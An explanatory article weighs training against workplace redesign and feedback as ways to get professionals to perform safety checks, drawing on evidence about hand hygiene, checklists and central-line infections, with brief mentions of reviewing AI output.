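# Training or redesign: what changes how professionals check their work, from hospitals to the review of AI output

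## Two ways to change how professionals check, and how they are ranked

Many professionals have to check something before acting on it. A nurse compares the name on a patient's wristband with the name on the drug chart. A lawyer looks up the cases a brief cites, and a software engineer reads a colleague's code before it goes into a product. More recently, professionals have also had to review text, code or advice produced by AI systems. They sometimes skip such checks, and their organisations can respond in two broad ways, by training staff or by changing the tools, defaults, reminders and records staff use. Factory and hospital safety bodies have long ranked training as the weaker option. This ranking has a clear logic and some evidence behind it, though less evidence than its wide use would suggest.

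A nurse is about to inject an antibiotic and knows that she must ask about allergies first, but a colleague calls her to the next bed. Two minutes later she comes back, picks up the syringe and gives the injection without asking. She would have learned nothing new from a course on drug allergies.

The same check could have failed for other reasons. A newly qualified nurse may not know that the drug is a kind of penicillin, so she doesn't see that the warning on the chart applies to it. An agency nurse may know this but have no login for the system that holds the allergy record, or have too many patients to find time to open it. People therefore miss a check because they lack the knowledge, because they are unable to do it, or because they don't do it at that moment. The third cause includes forgetting and the habit of skipping a step that has never yet turned up a problem. Where a machine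 has already proposed an answer, it also includes automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself.

Real cases mix these causes, but the remedies differ. Teaching can help someone who lacks knowledge but not someone who lacks a login, and it does little for the nurse with the syringe unless she remembers the lesson at the bedside.

### Education, environmental design and feedback

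Education and environmental design both aim to change checking behaviour, which is what a professional does to verify an output or complete a safety step, as distinct from what she knows or intends. Education, which includes courses, campaigns, leaflets and practice exercises, tries to do this through the person's knowledge, skill or attitude. Environmental design changes the work setting, such as the equipment, room layout, software, default settings, time available or number of staff on a shift. One common design device is the forcing function, which prevents the next step until someone has done the required one. For example, prescribing software can hold back every prescription until a pharmacist has checked it. A prompt is a milder device, a reminder, warning or question that appears at the moment of action but lets the user continue without complying.

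Feedback is measured performance reported to the person or team, such as a monthly figure for how often each doctor on a ward completed a required check. It doesn't teach content or change the task, so it makes sense to count it as a third kind of intervention.

Some measures fit more than one category. A checklist is design because it is an object in the workplace, and it is usually a prompt, since a team can tick the boxes without doing the steps. If the software won't open the next screen until the list is complete, the checklist becomes a forcing function, although it only forces the team to tick the boxes. A simulation is education when its purpose is to practise a skill, but a team that runs one on its own ward may also discover that the emergency drugs are in the wrong cupboard, and moving them is design. Researchers have also given emergency physicians a teaching video to use when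 they need to perform a rare procedure, with a thirty-second refresher followed by an interactive checklist of the steps. Large hospital campaigns often combine education, design and feedback in a multimodal programme, which can make it impossible to tell which part was responsible for any success.

### The hierarchy of effectiveness

The ranking of these measures comes from industrial safety, where the hazard is usually physical, such as a toxic chemical or a sharp tool. The version from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), *Hierarchy of Controls*, has five levels, from most to least preferred: elimination of the hazard, substitution of something less dangerous, engineering controls, administrative controls, and personal protective equipment. Training and written procedures are administrative controls, the second-lowest level. NIOSH prefers the top three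 levels because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". For example, a guard over a saw blade protects tired workers as well as alert ones. NIOSH also acknowledges that the lower levels can be effective, which others tend to omit when they borrow the scale.

In medication safety, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US body, ranks measures as high, medium or low leverage, and it ranks education low. Paslier, writing from within the institute, explains why in *Education Alone Is Ineffective at Improving Provider Skills*. Education depends on memory and vigilance. It doesn't prevent lapses, when a distracted person forgets what she knows. It rarely changes habits, because people who take shortcuts are usually working around a fault in the system and seldom lack knowledge, though they may not appreciate the risk. Its effects also wear off, so someone has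 to repeat it. High-leverage measures design the hazard out but are complicated to introduce. Low-leverage measures are quick and easy, which partly explains why hospitals use so many of them.

None of these bodies wants to abolish training. ISMP warns against relying on it alone in *Education is “predictably disappointing” and should never be relied upon alone* (2020). ECRI recommends layering strategies, such as staff education together with forcing functions and fail-safes, in *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness*.

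The hierarchy is in daily use. England's National Health Service teaches it to its patient safety specialists in a course that 483 people completed, according to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, a paper drawing on that programme. *From safety science to operational reality*, a study of recommendations from English safety investigations, uses the US Veterans Health Administration's scale, which ranks measures by effectiveness and by how much they depend on people's sustained compliance. Auditors of hospital plans also use such scales, generally with discouraging results. In *Analysis of an academic medical center's corrective action plan*, Stolte, Siwy and Tanios (2024) graded the 25 measures that a hospital proposed after a fatal medication error and rated two as high-leverage.

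In a factory, the most effective step in the hierarchy is to remove a hazardous chemical, so that nobody needs to be careful around it. A human check depends on someone being careful, so any measure that consists of people checking ranks low, however well the organisation supports it. The hierarchy is a good guide to whether an organisation should depend on human checks at all. Using it to rank ways of getting people to perform the remaining checks requires separate evidence.

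### The dispute over education

In a 2020 editorial in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Soong and Shojania argued against relying on education to improve care, calling it a low-value approach that is often necessary but rarely sufficient. They were responding to a national programme in Australia to cut unnecessary use of proton pump inhibitors, stomach-acid drugs that many patients keep taking long after they stop needing them. The programme sent general practitioners figures comparing their prescribing with that of colleagues nationwide, followed by mailed summaries, online resources, a self-audit tool and interactive cases. Dispensing fell by 1.7%, but the programme's main targets, the rates at which patients stopped the drug or moved to a lower dose, did not change significantly.

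Soong and Shojania described three situations in which teaching works poorly. In the first, clinicians already have the knowledge. Nearly all of them know the rule on hand hygiene, and one who forgets to ask about allergies has made a slip. In the second, clinicians lack knowledge, but they need it so rarely, or staff turn over so fast, that those taught have forgotten the lesson or left by the time it is needed. In the third, clinicians know and remember what to do, but something else prevents them from doing it. A general practitioner may accept that a patient with simple back pain needs no scan but order one anyway because the surgeon won't see the patient promptly without it.

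The argument about slips is persuasive, but the Australian programme is a less clear example than it looks. It began with feedback, so its small effect is evidence against a mixture of feedback and education. Nobody monitored how many doctors used the interactive parts. The public drug subsidy also did not cover the lower-strength form of esomeprazole, the most commonly prescribed drug in the group, so a doctor persuaded by the programme might still have found the stronger form cheaper. Part of the failure may therefore belong under "not being able".

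Soong and Shojania also distinguished passive from active education. Lectures, online modules and leaflets are the least effective. Visits by a trained colleague who discusses a doctor's own practice can work as well as feedback or computerised decision support, but they take more staff time. Mattick and Noble (2023) took the distinction further in *Education and educational interventions*, whose subtitle calls for "moving beyond information provision". If education means more than supplying information, poor results from leaflets are weak evidence about education as a whole.

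Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, applied the same complaint to the hierarchy. They used the NIOSH scale to sort 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned after searching their own procedures for hazards. One was a substitution, six were engineering controls, and 35 were administrative measures, which are classed as "weak". Liberati and colleagues suspected that the problem lay with the scale, not with the hospitals' ability to design safeguards.

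Of the 35 weak measures in their inventory, only three were training. The others included a trolley that kept the equipment for treating sepsis in one place, less noise during critical tasks, and more pharmacist hours on the ward, all of which are changes to the work environment. A weak rank on this scale is therefore a poor guide to whether a measure is training. The scales also disagree with each other. The State of Minnesota's *NCPS Patient Safety Intervention Hierarchy* reproduces a ranking from the National Center for Patient Safety of the US veterans' health system, and the Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* is closely related. Several measures rank a level higher in these hierarchies than they do when sorted by NIOSH's levels.

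| Measure | Rank in Liberati and colleagues, on the NIOSH scale | Rank in the Minnesota documents |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | Intermediate (engineering) | Stronger |
| More staff time | Weak (administrative) | Intermediate |
| Less noise and distraction | Weak (administrative) | Intermediate |
| Check by a second person | Weak (administrative) | Weaker, as "double checks" |

Liberati and colleagues also object that any such scale leaves out how well a measure suits the hazard. Where people lack knowledge of a procedure, training may do more than new equipment. They add that it leaves out what a measure needs from its surroundings to work, such as support from management and influential clinicians. They therefore recommend starting with the cause of the problem and a stated theory of how the measure will act on it. Soong and Shojania asked for much the same, so the two groups disagree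 less about practice than about the merits of the hierarchy. Liberati and colleagues classified plans and did not measure whether any of the 42 worked, so their study gives reasons to doubt the ranking but does not show that "weak" measures succeed.

The evidence for the ranking comes mostly from outside health care. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially where they worked without a "decision-to-use" by the workplace. Safety training alone was ineffective. These findings support the order of the hierarchy, and the point about decisions applies well to software, where a safeguard that a user must switch on differs greatly from one that is always running. But the outcome measured was injuries,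 and a machine guard prevents an injury without anyone checking anything, so the findings bear only indirectly on how to make a person read a document with care. About a third of the studies were of high quality, and Dyreborg and colleagues counted training among the interventions for which evidence remained limited.

### What the pooled trials found

Soong and Shojania allowed that education would have moderate value if it consistently delivered small to moderate improvements, because it costs so little. Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of health-care studies, has reviewed many trials that test whether it does. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* covers 215 studies of courses, seminars and workshops, from searches up to November 2016. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomised trials, up to June 2020, in which clinicians received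 measurements of their own performance. The figures below show how often professionals followed the practice an intervention was meant to encourage. All gains are in percentage points, so a rise from 60 to 64 occasions in every hundred is a gain of four points.

| Comparison | Evidence | Median gain (middle half of results) | Mean gain | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational meetings against no intervention | 65 comparisons | 4.0 (0.3 to 13.0) | 6.8 | Moderate |
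| Educational meetings alone against other interventions | 6 studies | 16.5 (0.8 to 16.5) | 10.0 | Low |
| Audit and feedback against control | 558 outcomes from 177 studies | 2.7 (0.0 to 8.6) | 6.2 | Moderate |

A typical educational meeting, then, changes what people do on about four occasions in a hundred. An earlier edition of the review had put the median at six points. For patients, the median gain was 0.1 points. The effect on practice varied widely, with a quarter of the comparisons showing a gain of about a third of a point or less and another quarter showing 13 points or more. This spread is a better guide to what a particular hospital can expect than the mean for meetings, whose very narrow confidence interval of 6.6 to 7.0 gives a false impression when the mean is quoted alone.

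Feedback looks no stronger than meetings. Its median effect is lower, but the two figures come from different trials of different behaviours, so they are not directly comparable. The reviewers also found that 56% of the study arms combined feedback with education, so teaching may account for part of the measured effect. Gains were larger when clinicians saw their own results rather than their team's, when the comparison was with top performers, and when the report included an action plan. Effects were smaller when feedback was given repeatedly, which the reviewers had not expected.

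In the middle row of the table, Cochrane's reviewers concluded that meetings may improve practice more than alternatives such as text messages, fees or office systems. If the hierarchy held everywhere, the alternatives should have done better. Six studies of assorted alternatives can't overturn the hierarchy, and the low certainty rating means that the true effect may differ a good deal from the estimate. Still, education has not reliably done worse than other interventions in direct comparisons.

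Both reviews include exploratory analyses of why some interventions did better. Gains from meetings tended to be larger when initial performance was poor, the behaviour was simpler and follow-up was shorter. They also tended to be larger in studies with a high risk of bias, so weak methods may partly explain some of the largest gains.

### How to read a trial of checking

The simplest study compares a group before and after a change. Suppose that the nurses on a ward check allergies on 50% of occasions, attend a course, and then check on 60%. The course seems to have gained ten points. But perhaps a well-publicised accident in the same month made everyone more careful. If a similar ward without the course went from 48% to 54%, six of the ten points would probably have come anyway, and the estimate for the course falls to four:

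(60 − 50) − (54 − 48) = 4 percentage points.

This is a controlled before-and-after study. Its weakness is that the two wards may differ in ways that affect the result. For example, the ward that volunteered may have a keener manager. Another design is to take many measurements over time and look for a break in the trend when the change is introduced. More than half of the accident studies that Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed used repeated measurements of some kind. A randomised trial deals with the problem more directly, because chance decides who gets the intervention, so keen managers and well-publicised accidents should be spread about equally between the two groups.

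Randomising individuals is often impractical, since nurses on one ward talk to each other and share the same dispensers and screens. Researchers then randomise whole wards, clinics or offices, in a cluster-randomised trial. People in one cluster resemble each other, so each additional person adds less information than an independent one would. With *n* people in clusters of size *m*, and a correlation ρ between members of the same cluster, the effective sample size is

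*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If a trial includes 500 nurses on ten wards of 50, and the correlation between nurses on the same ward is only 0.05, it provides about as much information as a trial of 145 independent nurses. Analysts who ignore this will overstate their certainty, and the Cochrane review of meetings found larger effects in studies with this type of error.

Relative figures need equal caution. If the share of checks performed rises from 20% to 24%, the increase is four percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. A rise from 80% to 84% is also four points, but a relative increase of only 5%. That second rise can also be accurately described as a 20% reduction in missed checks, from 20 in a hundred to 16. An organisation that wants to know how many more checks its staff will perform needs the absolute difference and the starting rate.

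The choice of outcome measure matters at least as much as how the groups are compared. Many evaluations of training test knowledge because a test is easy to give. In one project on preventing patients' falls, the mean score rose from 73.7% before the teaching to 85.2% six weeks after it. Judged by that test alone, the teaching would have looked successful, but the mean score was back to 76.4% at sixteen weeks, and clinical practice did not improve at any point.

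Records of completed checks have a different flaw, which is that a signature on a form or a click on "reviewed" shows only that somebody signed or clicked. That person may have compared the item carefully with the source or just signed out of habit, and making signatures compulsory will push the recorded rate towards 100% either way. Direct observation gets closer to the behaviour, but people may behave better while someone is watching. Even a check that is carried out can miss the fault, so some researchers plant known faults, called seeded errors, among real items and count how many the staff catch.

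## Hand hygiene in hospitals

Hand cleaning between patients is a safety step rather than a check on work, but staff skip it for many of the same reasons they skip checks. It takes seconds, nearly everyone in a hospital knows the rule, and hospitals have tried to improve it through education, design and feedback. The research is therefore a good test of whether redesign works better than training when lack of knowledge is not the main problem.

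Health workers pick up microbes from a patient or a bed rail and carry them to the next patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks them to clean their hands at five moments: before touching a patient, before a clean or aseptic procedure, after a risk of exposure to body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings (Clancy, Delungahawatta and Dunne, 2021, *Hand-hygiene-related clinical trials reported between 2014 and 2020*). Staff can wash with soap and water or use an alcohol-based hand rub, which is quicker and needs no sink. Researchers count each of these moments as an opportunity, and compliance is the percentage of opportunities at which workers cleaned their hands.

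Compliance with hand hygiene is usually low. A WHO review cited in *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital* (Luangasanatip, Hongsuwan and colleagues, 2015) found mean baseline compliance of 38.7%, with a range from 5% to 89%.

Staff cannot always wash their hands as often as they should. Sinks may be far from the bed, frequent washing irritates the skin, and the busiest staff need to wash most often. In a survey at the University of Geneva Hospitals in the 1990s, compliance was 59% in paediatrics, where staff had about eight occasions to wash per patient per hour, and 36% in intensive care, where they had about 20. If every trip to a sink took a minute, 20 trips would take a third of the hour. Other staff forget, or believe that gloves make washing unnecessary. Staff who don't wash also rarely see the harm, because an infection appears days later and could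 have come from anyone.

### The five parts of the WHO strategy

WHO launched its hand hygiene campaign in 2005 with a five-part strategy. The table uses the current names of the parts, as given in *WHO Global Research Agenda for Hand Hygiene Improvement in Health Care* (Allegranzi, Tartari and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | What the hospital does | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| System change | Provides hand rub where staff treat patients, and water, soap and towels | Design |
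| Training and education | Teaches why hand hygiene matters and how to do it | Education |
| Evaluation and feedback | Measures compliance and reports it to staff | Feedback |
| Reminders and communications | Puts up posters, or prompts staff in person or electronically | Mostly design (prompts) |
| Institutional safety climate | Has managers take part and make hand hygiene a priority | Mixed |

Posters are hard to classify. A poster that tells staff to use the dispenser below it is a prompt, but one that explains how hands spread infection is closer to education. Safety climate is a broader category, since it can mean that managers pay for more dispensers or that they clean their own hands in front of staff.

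Some hospitals add goals, rewards or accountability. Goals extend feedback by giving a person or ward a target. Rewards have included money, chocolate bars and pizza, and accountability makes individuals or units answer for their results. Rewards and accountability fall outside education, design and feedback because they change what happens to people depending on whether they comply.

### The Geneva programme

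The WHO strategy grew out of a campaign at a Geneva hospital, which Pittet and colleagues (2000) described in *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene*. The hospital made alcohol rub available at the bedside and promoted it with posters. In seven surveys between December 1994 and December 1997, observers recorded more than 20,000 occasions that called for hand hygiene. Compliance rose from 48% to 66%.

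Over roughly the same period, the share of patients with a hospital-acquired infection fell from 16.9% in 1994 to 9.9% in 1998. Transmission of MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many common antibiotics, fell from 2.16 to 0.93 episodes per 10,000 patient-days.

Pittet and colleagues credited much of the improvement to the bedside hand rub, and their data offer some support. Washing with soap and water stayed about level while disinfection with the rub increased, so the rub accounted for the gain. Staff used 3.5 litres of rub per 1,000 patient-days in 1993 and 15.4 litres in 1998, and better behaviour under observation can't alone explain that increase.

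But the posters promoted the rub too, so both the posters' advice and the convenience of the dispensers could have led nurses to use more rub and the same amount of soap. To separate these effects, the hospital would have needed some wards with only dispensers and others with only posters, but it ran the whole campaign everywhere. Compliance improved only among nurses and nursing assistants. It remained poor among doctors, so neither the rub nor the posters were enough for them.

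The lack of a comparison hospital matters for the infection figures as well, because infections might have fallen anyway. Luangasanatip and colleagues describe an English study that compared nine hospitals that ran a safety programme including hand hygiene with nine matched hospitals that did not. In both groups, use of soap and hand rub rose and MRSA infections fell substantially, and there was no evidence that the programme made a difference.

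*WHO first global patient safety challenge in Hong Kong* (Lam, Ching and colleagues, 2011) reports on a pilot with control wards. Hand hygiene compliance rose from 23.8% to 55.7% on wards that received education, hand rub at the point of care and posters, and from 22.2% to 25.3% on the control wards. The net gain of about 29 percentage points is hard to attribute to a general trend. But the wards received all three measures together, so the pilot can't show which of them mattered.

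### The evidence for each component

Cochrane's *Methods to improve healthcare worker hand hygiene to decrease infection* comes closer to an answer because it sorts studies by what the hospitals changed. It covers 26 studies, 14 of them randomised trials, found in searches up to October 2016. The studies differed too much to pool, so the reviewers described each effect in words and graded their certainty in it.

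| What the hospital changed | Kind | Studies (centres) | Effect on compliance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed hand rub close to the point of use | Design | 1 (1) | Probably a slight improvement | Moderate |
| Added cues such as signs or scent | Design | 3 (3) | Perhaps a slight improvement | Low |
| Educated staff | Education | 2 (2) | Perhaps an improvement | Low |
| Reported performance to staff | Feedback | 6 (21) | Perhaps an improvement | Low |
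| Used some of the WHO parts | Multimodal | 5 (56) | Perhaps a slight improvement | Low |
| Used all the WHO parts | Multimodal | 5 (184) | Unclear | Very low |
| Used all the WHO parts and others | Multimodal | 6 (15) | Perhaps a slight improvement | Low |

The evidence for the placement of hand rub has the highest certainty grade, as the hierarchy of effectiveness would predict. But the improvement was slight, and the evidence comes from one study in one centre. The reviewers did not call the effect of education slight, but that is no reason to prefer education, because its evidence comes from only two studies and is of low certainty. Feedback has more evidence, and the reviewers thought it probably also reduced infections slightly, though only one study supports that finding.

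The reviewers gave the evidence for the full WHO strategy the worst grade, very low certainty, which means they could not tell whether the strategy improved compliance, not that they found it ineffective. Every study in the review had at least two sources of high or unclear risk of bias. The most common concerns were that people knew who was receiving the intervention and that other changes might have affected the result.

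Later trials have not clearly shown which approach works best. Clancy and colleagues reviewed 57 trials from 2014 to 2020, 36 of which used the WHO framework or a variation of it. These trials were also too varied to pool, and the reviewers concluded that single measures and multimodal programmes can both achieve modest to moderate improvements.

### Pooling the results in a network

Luangasanatip and colleagues pooled some of the evidence from studies published up to February 2014. They screened 3,639 studies and kept 41 that met minimum design standards, 32 of which used repeated measurements over time. Where the raw figures were sufficient, they projected the earlier trend in compliance forward and estimated how far actual compliance departed from it.

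They then combined 12 comparisons in a network meta-analysis, a method that uses indirect evidence where direct evidence is missing. For example, if one study compares the WHO strategy with no programme and another compares it with education alone, the two results together give an estimate of education alone against no programme, even though no study has compared the two directly.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of compliance are the share of opportunities taken divided by the share missed, so compliance of 38.7% means odds of 38.7/61.3, or 0.63. The network gives an odds ratio of 6.51 for the WHO strategy against no programme. Applied to that starting rate, it implies

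0.63 × 6.51 ≈ 4.11, and 4.11 / (1 + 4.11) ≈ 80% compliance.

The right-hand column below repeats this calculation for each strategy to illustrate what the ratios mean. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, each of which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

| Strategy, against no programme | Odds ratio | Compliance implied from a start of 38.7% |
|---|---|---|
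| One measure alone (system change or education) | 4.30 (0.43 to 46.57) | 73% (21% to 97%) |
| WHO strategy | 6.51 (1.58 to 31.91) | 80% (50% to 95%) |
| WHO strategy with goals, rewards or accountability | 11.83 (2.67 to 53.79) | 88% (63% to 97%) |

On this evidence the WHO strategy works, since even the low end of its range is an 11-percentage-point rise in compliance, but the size of the benefit is far less certain. The network meta-analysis can't show whether training or redesign works better, because it puts education and system change in the same category. It also can't show whether adding goals, rewards and accountability to the WHO strategy helps, because the odds ratio was 1.82 with an interval from 0.2 to 12.2.

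One hospital began with compliance of 51%, and the re-analysis credited its programme with an average gain of 83 points, which together exceed 100%. This is possible because compliance had been falling before the programme and the model measured the gain against a continued fall, so the estimate is reliable only if compliance would have kept falling without the programme.

Randomised trials give better evidence on goals. Huis and colleagues, whose trial is in the review, randomised 67 wards in three Dutch hospitals. Compliance rose from 23% to 42% on wards that used most of the WHO strategy, and from 20% to 53% on wards that also set goals, which is 14 points more. The wards that set goals also had coaching for their managers and teams, so the extra gain can't all be attributed to the goals.

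Fuller and colleagues ran a trial in 60 wards in England and Wales. According to *Improving physician hand hygiene compliance using behavioural theories*, the intervention combined feedback with personal action plans. Only 33 of the wards carried it out. Among those, compliance rose by 13 to 18 points in intensive care and by 10 to 13 points on wards for elderly patients. Across all the wards assigned to the programme, the gain was only 7 to 9 points in intensive care, and there was none on the wards for elderly patients. The lower figures are the better guide for a hospital considering such a programme, because some of its wards will probably not carry it out either.

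Luangasanatip and colleagues pooled the two trials on this stricter basis and found an odds ratio of 1.35 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.76). That would raise compliance on a ward from 50% to about 57%.

### Studies that separate the parts

A few studies in the same review isolated one component or held one constant. In China, researchers randomised individual nurses to an education programme or to nothing. Education raised compliance by 33 percentage points before contact with patients, from about 25%, and by 20 points after contact, from about 37%. The confidence intervals are wide, but these gains are far larger than the four points typical of educational meetings, perhaps because the behaviour was simple and compliance was low to begin with. In surgical intensive care, a controlled study with a high risk of bias found no evidence that a series of lectures made staff clean their hands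 more often.

In a Canadian trial, having alcohol rub at the point of care did not produce good compliance by itself. All 30 hospital units had it, but compliance was only 16%. Adding the usual education, feedback and visual reminders did not help much. Units randomised to receive them ended up with compliance 6.3 percentage points higher than the rest, and there was no difference in how many patients acquired MRSA.

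*The Influence of Improved Access to Alcohol-Based Hand Rub* (McDavid, Ly and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from 11 public hospitals and clinics in Belize that received wall-mounted dispensers and a 20-minute online course. The share of patient-care rooms with a working dispenser rose from 44% to 63%, but hand hygiene compliance was 52% before and 50% after. The observers had told staff that they were recording how often different procedures took place, which should have limited any extra effort staff made to clean their hands while being watched.

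Yet in the same data, the odds of compliance were nearly four times as high where only rub was present as where staff had only soap and water. If rub causes better compliance, more dispensers should have raised the total. The rooms with rub may have differed in other ways, or declining fear of COVID-19 may have offset a real benefit, as McDavid and colleagues suggest. The study had no control group to distinguish these possibilities. In addition, a median of only 44% of staff completed the education course, and three sites had not installed the new dispensers by the follow-up, though excluding those three did not change the findings.

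Another new study is less informative. Yildirim, Seren Intepeler and Lam (2026), in *Multifaceted Interventions Based on Education and Recognition to Enhance Nurses' Compliance*, provided supplies that wards in a Turkish hospital lacked and gave the nurses a two-hour class. Six months later, the nurses rated their own compliance with a range of infection precautions at 15.8 out of 20, up from 13.7. The study had no control group, and nurses who have attended a class on precautions have an obvious reason to report that they follow them.

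### The observer effect

Most of the compliance figures above come from observers on wards, and staff clean their hands more often when someone is watching. Researchers call this the observer effect or Hawthorne effect, and have measured it using dispensers that record each use electronically.

*Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (2015) reports that staff in one intensive care unit used the hand hygiene dispensers 21 times an hour during observation and 8 times an hour during the rest of the same shifts. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that, in the later phase of a study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, human observers recorded 65% compliance, while an electronic system recorded 40% when no observer was present.

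The effect also fades quickly. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues tracked more than 365,000 dispenser uses on two transplant wards in Toronto. Staff in the room nearest the auditor cleaned their hands about 2.5 times as often as usual, and staff further away showed a smaller increase. The effect lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found the same immediate return to normal in a German intensive care unit. A trained student observed compliance of 70%, and they estimated the unobserved rate at about 53%. Their own counts suggest that it was nearer 47%, because staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour under observation and 2.6 times on other days, a drop of a third. The observer's identity also seems to matter, since a well-known hygiene specialist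 had consistently recorded 80% to 85% on the same unit.

A hospital that relies on such audits will therefore greatly overestimate its staff's compliance. A trial can still detect a real improvement if observers inflate compliance equally before and after a programme, or equally in both groups. But regular audit and feedback may teach staff what the auditors look for, so that compliance rises only while they are present. The network meta-analysis is exposed to this problem because it used only directly observed compliance. Of the 41 studies in the wider review, 14 partly avoided it by using objective measures such as rub consumption, or by keeping observers unaware of which wards had the intervention.

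Staff who clean their hands twice as often when an auditor walks in evidently know the rule and can reach the hand rub. More teaching about the rule is therefore unlikely to help them, as Rahe and colleagues argue. They also conclude that extra training and feedback brought no lasting improvement on their unit, which had been promoting hand hygiene for years. Their figures do not establish this, because they compare observed with unobserved periods, not the unit before and after the training.

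Electronic monitoring can record that someone used a dispenser, but not whether they did so before touching a patient. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* notes that direct observation is still widely regarded as the gold standard because it can cover all five moments for hand hygiene. Allegranzi and colleagues add that little is known about the long-term benefits or unintended effects of electronic systems.

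### How long improvements last

Fear can raise compliance quickly, but not for long. Staff at Singapore General Hospital cleaned their hands diligently during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, but stopped being so diligent once it ended. *Impact of a hospital-wide hand hygiene promotion strategy on healthcare-associated infections* (Ling and How, 2012) reports that compliance was 20% in January 2007 and reached 61% in 2010, after the hospital adopted the WHO strategy, though again there was no comparison group.

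*A statewide approach to systematising hand hygiene behaviour in hospitals*, an Australian paper from 2009, notes that few earlier programmes had kept their gains beyond the initial phase. Later evidence is more encouraging but still limited. The Dutch wards in the trial of goals held their improvement for six months. Two programmes in the review by Luangasanatip and colleagues ran for at least two years with no sign of a decline in compliance, and both combined most or all of the WHO parts with goals and rewards. Compliance was measured while these programmes were still running, so the results don't show what happens when the goals and rewards stop.

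## Checklists in intensive care and operating theatres

Inserting a line into a vein or preparing a patient for surgery takes many steps, and leaving one out can cause an infection or worse. A checklist puts the steps in front of the team so that nobody has to rely on memory. Bloodstream infections fell by about two thirds after intensive care units in Michigan adopted a checklist, but deaths and complications barely changed after hospitals across Ontario adopted one for surgery. The Michigan checklist was part of a much wider programme, and a checklist can add less where staff already perform most of its steps.

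### The Michigan programme

A central line is a thin tube that runs through a large vein and ends close to the heart. It can let bacteria into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) cited an estimate that such infections cause up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units. Their programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing lines the patient no longer needs. US guidelines already recommended all five, so the programme aimed to get clinicians to follow them every time.

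| What the units did | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|
| Taught clinicians about infection and how to prevent it | Education |
| Kept the supplies for inserting a line together in one cart | Design |
| Used a checklist of the practices | Design (prompt) |
| Stopped a clinician who was not following them, except in an emergency | Design (a forcing function operated by people) |
| Discussed at daily rounds whether each line could come out | Design (prompt) |
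| Reported infections to the team monthly and infection rates quarterly | Feedback |

A doctor can ignore a paper checklist more easily than a colleague who has permission to halt the procedure. When a nurse holds the checklist while a doctor inserts the line, that permission lets her interrupt the doctor, who outranks her.

The programme also dealt with a supply problem that teaching could not fix. When it began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals kept it in their central-line carts.

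Researchers count these infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). The mean rate across units fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the reduction estimated with a statistical model was 66%. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The median can be zero even while infections continue, because a typical unit had only about 450 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 per 1,000, the expected number of infections would be 0.6, and about half of such units would report none by chance.

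Pronovost and colleagues could not randomise the units, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. They also collected no infection rates from units outside the programme. Of the 103 units that supplied data, 48 had no figures from before the programme, though infection rates fell even more in the 53 with continuous records. Nobody observed the insertions, so the study can't show which steps clinicians performed more often, or whether the checklist mattered more than the cart, the stopping rule or the feedback. The units were also introducing a daily goals sheet, a programme to prevent pneumonia and a programme to improve safety culture.

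Later research with comparison groups suggests that at least part of the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. It also describes a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

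### The attempt to repeat it in England

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version, Matching Michigan, in more than 200 intensive care units from April 2009 to March 2011. Adult units in the first group to join initially reported 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. By the end, the rate across all adult units was 1.48, so on the headline figure England had matched Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later surveillance report, reports a 60% fall but notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections.

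The programme had a better design than Michigan's. Units joined in four successive groups, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Each new group started at about the rate that the previous one had reached after joining, so infections were falling just as fast in units that had not yet begun. Infections that patients acquired before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate.

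Much of the work had probably been done before the programme began. The Department of Health had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and the first English units started from less than half of Michigan's mean infection rate. The waiting units were also an imperfect comparison, because they knew the programme was coming and could start early. Any effect of Matching Michigan was too small to distinguish from a strong existing trend, but the figures don't rule one out.

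Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. They sorted the 17 by how much staff credited the programme for their practices. The programme transformed one unit, boosted existing efforts in five, and made little difference in 11. Units where it made little difference could still be careful. On most units staff had the cart or a prepared pack and used full drapes, and hand washing was consistently good. Even the two units outside the programme used the recommended practices.

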